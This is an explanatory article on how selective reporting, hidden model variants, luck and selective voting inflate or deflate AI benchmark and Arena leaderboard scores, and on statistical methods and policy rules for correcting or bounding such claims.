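A developer may also drop a benchmark because it is faulty. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults, such as wrong answers in the scoring key, in 25.7% of the tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of models. The agent makes mistakes, but it found about two-thirds of the faults that another benchmark's maintainers had corrected independently.

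OpenAI had already stopped using SWE-bench Verified for its internal evaluations, and had named two tasks as examples of unreliable grading. Wang and colleagues' agent flagged both tasks without having seen OpenAI's explanation. A missing score is less suspicious when outsiders can check the developer's reason for omitting it, as they can here. But the developer is still choosing benchmarks by their results if it would have kept this one after a better score.

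Unravelling is even less likely when a developer has several scores for the same benchmark. If it publishes an adapted ARC-AGI-3 score and withholds the standard one, readers still see a score and may not realise that another is missing. The developer gains little by withholding the standard score, though, if outsiders can run that version themselves.

### Tests on which a low score is welcome

Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on which results are good news. On most benchmarks, a higher score makes a model more attractive. But developers also test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and a low score on these tests can support a decision to release it. For example, a developer can cite a score below that of human experts as a reason to rule out a serious risk.

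Developers' choices about which results to report can also bias scores downwards. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on one attempt, and human experts solve 40%. With a single attempt per task, the model appears well below the experts. If a task counts as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds, the model scores about 89%. A developer advertising its model's abilities would prefer to report 89%, while one trying to show that the model is safe would prefer 20%. Someone misusing the model could make many attempts, although they might not be able to tell which answer was right.

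Readers need to know how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti helped write STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Their 2025 paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the standard with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the standard's 23 criteria were met or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated specifically which results would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk.

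The o3 report shows how the version of a test can hide progress. In a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, OpenAI asked models to choose a single correct answer. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, suggesting that the newer model was no more capable. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, which is harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

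Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI's report named the answer format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later, so this case is not evidence that OpenAI chose the easier version to hide an improvement. But a reader of the original report could not have known that a harder version would show a difference between the two models.

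The choice of comparison also matters. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. This showed that it was better than its predecessors, but not whether it was good enough to be worrying. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the other three. The comparison is not exact, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

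Three reports from the more open companies cannot represent the whole industry, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. They also had to judge for themselves whether a report met each criterion, though they invited the companies to object to their assessments.

Outsiders can't always supply missing information by repeating the tests. The report on Claude Opus 4 included a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question. Readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts that are easy to look up or required a detailed plan, which would affect what a low score meant.

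## Correcting or bounding a score from a selected record

The right correction depends on how much of the selection is visible. Anyone who can rerun a test can measure the luck in a score directly. If every entry on a leaderboard is public, a statistician can estimate the luck from the existing results. If variants or losses are hidden, an auditor can only calculate how many hidden results it would take to overturn a published lead.

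### Retesting on fresh data

Suppose a developer tests ten variants on a benchmark of 500 questions. In the long run, each variant answers 70% of such questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the highest of the ten is typically about 73%. On 500 new questions, the variant with that score will average 70%, because those questions weren't used to choose it.

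A retest removes different sources of inflation depending on what is new about it. If a model gets the same questions right every time, running it again on the old questions gives 73% again, because all of its luck lay in which questions the benchmark contained. New questions from the same source remove that luck, along with any benefit from memorised answers. But if the developer trained the model on similar questions, the model really is better at questions of that kind, and a new set will not lower its score. Only a different kind of task can show whether the improvement carries over.

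Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to tune a model to them, but it doesn't remove luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that the highest of many noisy scores is too high on a private benchmark as well.

On a retest, the winner in the example should drop by about 3 points through luck alone, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. A lower score is therefore not in itself a sign of cheating, though a drop of 10 points would need another explanation.

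The auditor should also score the new results separately, because pooling them with the old ones keeps part of the luck.

### When every entry is visible

New questions are expensive to write, and older models may no longer be available to test. Xu and colleagues estimate the luck from the original results instead, provided that they have every entry's result on every task. Their main example is the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. In February 2026 its leaderboard had 173 entries, each a model combined with the software that runs it. The calculation has five steps:

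1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, putting each one back before drawing the next.
2. Score all 173 entries on the drawn tasks and find the winner.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all 500. The difference is usually positive, because luck helps an entry to win.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores based on 500 tasks contain less noise than scores based on 268.

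The result is the amount to subtract from the leader's score. For SWE-bench Verified it was 0.90 points, which lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The same steps give a correction for every other rank. The third-place entry's score fell from 78.8% to 78.2%, narrowing the gap to the leaders from 0.4 points to 0.1.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, but it treats the gaps between the observed scores as real. If two entries are equally strong and one was lucky, the lucky one scores higher in too many of the resamples, and the calculation underestimates the effect of luck. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, so closely matched entries change places more often. Statisticians call this an m-out-of-N bootstrap, where N is the number of tasks and m is the number drawn.

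Xu and colleagues prove that their correction removes the main part of the bias as a benchmark grows. The proof assumes that the entries fall into groups of exactly equal strength with clear gaps between them, and that m/N approaches zero. Neither assumption holds closely in practice. The paper sets m to N^0.9, which is 54% of the tasks for SWE-bench Verified and would fall to 10% only on a benchmark with ten billion tasks. The main evidence for the method is therefore its performance in tests.

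In the most direct test of the correction, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the entries on one half and used the other as a retest. The first-placed entry scored on average 2.38 points higher on the ranking half than on the retest, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. (Luck is about 1.4 times as large on half a benchmark as on the whole.) In simulated benchmarks, where they knew each entry's true strength, the correction cut the winner's average error from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical size of the error in a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55. The method therefore removes most of the average bias, but a single corrected score can easily be off by a point or more. It may also overcorrect when the real differences between entries are about as large as the noise.

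The correction also depends somewhat on the settings. When the researchers checked whether it mattered that many tasks come from the same software project, they got corrections of 1.12 to 1.20 points, compared with 0.90 in the main analysis. The correction is therefore uncertain by a few tenths of a point, which is as much as the gap between first and third place.

The same resamples show how secure the ranking is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues calculated a range of ranks that covered at least 80% of the resamples. They then put entries in the same tier as long as all their ranges shared at least one rank. The top tier of SWE-bench Verified contains 13 of the 173 entries, and all 13 ranges include sixth place. With 95% ranges, the tier would contain 24 entries.

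During 2025 the record on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.90 points. This comparison is rough because the researchers estimated the luck for the February 2026 leaderboard, not for the shorter lists on which those records were set. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was for an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks, where 19 of 81 models shared the top tier. Halving the luck takes about four times as many tasks.

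The bootstrap can re-rank only the entries it is given. Suppose one entry is 10 points ahead of all the others. It wins almost every resample, so the correction is close to zero. But if its developer secretly chose it from 27 equally strong variants with independent errors, its score on 500 tasks could be about 4 points too high. The public results would not reveal this, and Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases their method does not cover.

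### When variants are hidden

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many variants a developer could have hidden with a published lead still holding. They do not estimate how many were actually hidden. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal had a similar idea in 1979, when he calculated how many unpublished studies showing no effect would be needed to overturn a published finding.

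Let z be the lead over a competitor divided by the lead's standard error. If a developer tests one variant that is no better than the competitor, z exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time. With k independent tries, the chance that every z stays below a threshold c is Φ(c)^k, where Φ(c) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below c. With 27 tries, the threshold has to rise from 1.645 to 2.90 to keep the risk of a false lead at 5%.

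Variants of one model are rarely independent, though, because they tend to fail on the same questions. If 27 variants gave identical answers on a fixed benchmark, they would all get the same score, and the developer would gain nothing by testing more than one. The variants' leads over a competitor also share some error, because they are all measured against the same competitor score. If that score is low by chance, it inflates all 27 leads.

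Yang and Chen combine both effects in one number, the correlation r between the leads of two variants:

r = 1 − (1 − ρw) / (2(1 − ρb))

Here ρw is the correlation between the scores of two variants, and ρb is the correlation between a variant's score and the competitor's. If no variant is better than the competitor, the chance that the largest of k leads exceeds z is the average of

1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))^k

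over all values of H, a standard normal variable that represents the shared luck. The next table gives the thresholds for 27 variants when ρb is 0.5, about the average that Yang and Chen measured between developers.

| Correlation between variants (ρw) | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 19 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
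| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1 |

27 hidden variants may need only as much correction as 5 independent tries if the correlation between them is 0.86, or as much as 19 if it is 0.42. An auditor should use the lowest correlation between any two variants, because an average could hide one unusual variant that gives the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

It is hard to know which correlation to assume, because the answer depends on what a repeat of the benchmark would change. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 general knowledge questions and 1,319 mathematics problems. With all the questions pooled, the correlation was 0.90. But a leaderboard that averages the two test scores gives each test equal weight, and scores on the smaller mathematics test are much noisier. That test accounted for 91% of the noise in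 the average, and the variants agreed less on it, so the correlation between the average scores was only 0.46. When the researchers treated the choice of knowledge subjects as random too, this correlation rose to 0.92.

The correlation also depends on the training method. Among variants of a larger Qwen model, the typical correlation was 0.56 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.81 after training on preferences between answers. Yang and Chen had no data on the private variants of leading laboratories, so applying these figures to Google or Meta is guesswork.

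They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired ranking of models by their average score on six benchmarks. Of 394 leads between neighbouring entries from different providers, 391 failed the ordinary test, with a threshold of 1.645 standard errors, even assuming nobody had hidden a variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Such small leads are expected when nearly 400 models share one scale, and models far apart on the list could still differ clearly. Hidden variants are therefore a secondary problem for most claims about adjacent ranks.

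The first-placed model's lead, at 2.61 standard errors, was one of the three that passed. The table shows how many variants, including the published one, its developer could have tested before the lead lost its support. The auditor estimates the standard error and ρb from the winner's own results, which selection may also have distorted, and the last column allows for this.

| Lowest correlation between variants | Variants allowed, simple calculation | Variants allowed, with estimated inputs |
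|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

For the lead to remain credible if the developer tried 27 variants, the lowest correlation would have to be at least 0.85 under the stricter calculation. In 12 families of public models that Yang and Chen examined on the same leaderboard, the lowest correlation within a family was never above 0.79. At a correlation of 0.56, the lead is credible if the developer tried five variants but not if it tried twenty, and nobody outside the company knows which number is right.

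Arena is a less favourable case than a fixed benchmark because each variant gets its own battles and voters, rather than answering the same questions as the others. Yang and Chen fitted ratings to 135,632 public battles and found correlations from −0.05 to −0.02 for five pairs of models from the same provider. With correlations near zero, r is about one half because of the shared competitor, and a lead must reach 2.73 standard errors to pass a test that allows for 27 variants. The first-placed model led by 2.47 standard errors, which passes the ordinary test but not this one. A lead of 3.9 standard errors further down the list passed both. These results are only illustrative, because Yang and Chen did not reproduce Arena's full rating method.

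All these calculations assume that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any results. If it builds new variants in response to its scores, the guarantee no longer holds. The method also tests only whether at least one of the developer's variants is truly better than the competitor. It does not account for the real improvement a developer gains by having many variants to choose from.

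### When results may be missing

By the earlier formula, a player who logs wins with probability w and losses with probability l ends up 400 × log10(w/l) points too high. The ratio that would account for an entire lead of D points is therefore

w/l = 10^(D/400)

| Lead | Ratio that would erase it | Share of losses hidden, if every win counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.06 | 6% |
| 30 points | 1.19 | 16% |
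| 100 points | 1.78 | 44% |
| 200 points | 3.16 | 68% |
| 400 points | 10 | 90% |

A 30-point lead disappears if wins were 1.19 times as likely as losses to be recorded. An auditor can ask whether such a ratio is plausible. In a chess club whose members report their own results, a player who reported every win could reach it by hiding one loss in six. That would be easy, but hiding nine in ten would be hard to keep from the opponents. When sampling error is taken into account, a smaller ratio could be enough to erase the lead. If the 95% interval for the 30-point lead runs from 18 to 42 points, a ratio of 1.11 brings the lower end to zero.

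An auditor who also knows how many games were played can put bounds on the lead. In the earlier example, player A's record against B shows 64 wins and 18 losses, which implies a lead of 220 points. Suppose the club's calendar shows that the two played 100 games. The 18 missing games could all be losses or all be wins, so A won between 64 and 82 of the 100, which corresponds to a lead of between 100 and 263 points. This range requires no assumption about why the games are missing, and A is ahead of B even at its lower end.

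With many missing results, such a range is too wide to be useful. If visitors vote in half of an arena's battles and prefer model A in 55% of their votes, A could be preferred in anywhere from 27.5% to 77.5% of all battles, so its lead could be anywhere from −168 to +215 points. To narrow the range, the auditor has to assume a limit on the ratio. For example, if visitors are at most 10% more likely to vote after one result than after the other, the error is at most 17 points in either direction. If the measured lead is 30 points, the true lead is then between 13 and 47.

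Instead of relying on this assumption, a site could take a random sample of the visitors who leave without voting and ask them which answer they preferred. The sample could be small, but most of the people in it would have to reply, because those who reply may have different preferences from those who don't.

### Rules that would leave less to guess

Some of this guesswork would be unnecessary if leaderboards recorded more. Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. Auditors could then count the variants and correct for luck, as they do on SWE-bench Verified.

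Arena's main argument against this, made in an introductory post when the site was called LMArena, is that it publishes scores only for publicly available models so that the community can use them and verify the results. Arena also argued that private tests give visitors early access to new models and a chance to influence them. Developers might test less if every weak prototype left a public score. These are good reasons not to rank unreleased models alongside released ones, but weaker reasons for hiding how many variants a developer tested, because Arena could publish the number and the anonymous scores once the chosen model is out.

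Singh and colleagues also want a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time per developer. In the earlier case of variants whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of three appears about 18 points better than the family average, compared with 42 for the best of 27. A limit would also spread Arena's data more evenly. But a developer could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three. A limit on the total would prevent this, though it would make it harder for developers to find their best model.

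Registration in advance would still let developers test as many variants as they like. Yang and Chen suggest that a leaderboard ask each developer for the number of candidates and a record of how it fixed the set before receiving any feedback. The leaderboard could then publish a sensitivity curve next to the score. The number alone would not show whether the developer created later candidates in response to earlier scores. The main practical objection is that developers improve models by testing and revising them, so many could not honestly register a fixed set. Arena also could not detect variants that a company had already compared in its own tests.

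Arena made the mildest proposal. In its 2025 reply to the audit, it planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. According to its changelog, Arena instead introduced a "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025. The label applies to every model that a developer tests anonymously and then releases, however many variants the developer tried. Arena removes it once the model has "enough fresh votes", but does not specify how many.

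A label warns readers but does not correct the score. In the earlier example of 27 identical copies, if Arena pooled 2,000 new votes with the old ones, the winner's score would still be about 8 points too high. A score based only on the new votes would not have this bias, but its standard error would be about 8 points, compared with roughly 5.5 for 4,000 ordinary votes. Arena calculated Claude Fable 5's score this way in July 2026.

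The next table compares the proposals with Arena's policy in late October 2026.

| Proposal | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every private variant's score | No. Arena shares the results only with the developer, which can also withdraw a variant during the test |
| Limit the number of variants | No fixed number, but tests are "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Commit to a test before seeing the results | Only for public models, whose tests Arena does not stop once they have begun |
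| Mark scores that rest on votes from before the release | Yes, until there are "enough" new votes |

Arena has also adopted rules that would have applied to Llama 4 Maverick. A developer can now get a score listed shortly before the full release if it offers the model in Arena's ordinary chat and publicly promises to release it within two weeks. It must confirm in writing that the version on Arena and the released version are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The April 2026 version of the policy already included these rules. They ensure that a score belongs to the model people can use, but they don't show how many other models the developer tried first.

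### Auditing a lead on Arena

In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall list with 1527 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology news site. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Neon came next with 1520 and 1513, and Meta's Muse Wonder was fourth with 1511. Did Google really have a better model than Meta by the standards of Arena's visitors?

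The lead is 16 points, so Gemini 4 Carbon should score 52.3% against Muse Wonder. The strength of the evidence for this lead depends on the number of votes. The table assumes the same number of decisive votes for each model, evenly matched opponents and uncorrelated scores. The last column uses Yang and Chen's method and counts the published model as one of the variants.

| Votes per model | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors | Variants the lead can survive |
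|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.5 points | 1.0 | none |
| 3,000 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 6.9 | 2.3 | about 6 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 3.3 | more than 100 |

Google's public models count toward this allowance. With Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in joint 18th place, the list includes four models from the family, and the comparison with Meta uses the best of them. With 3,000 votes per model, the lead would not be convincing even if Google had no private variants. With 5,000, it would remain convincing only if Google had no more than about two private variants. With 10,000, hidden variants would no longer be a serious objection. These limits are somewhat too strict if most of the votes came after release, because those votes did not affect Google's choice of model.

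Collecting more votes does not correct for selective voting. A 16-point lead corresponds to a win-to-loss ratio of 1.10, so selective voting would account for the whole lead if visitors voted in 12% of the battles in which they preferred Gemini 4 Carbon's answer and in 10.9% of those in which they preferred the opponent's. Even with 10,000 votes per model, the 95% interval for the lead starts at about 6 points, which a 4% relative difference in turnout would erase. To rule this out, Arena would have to find out which answers visitors preferred when they left without voting.
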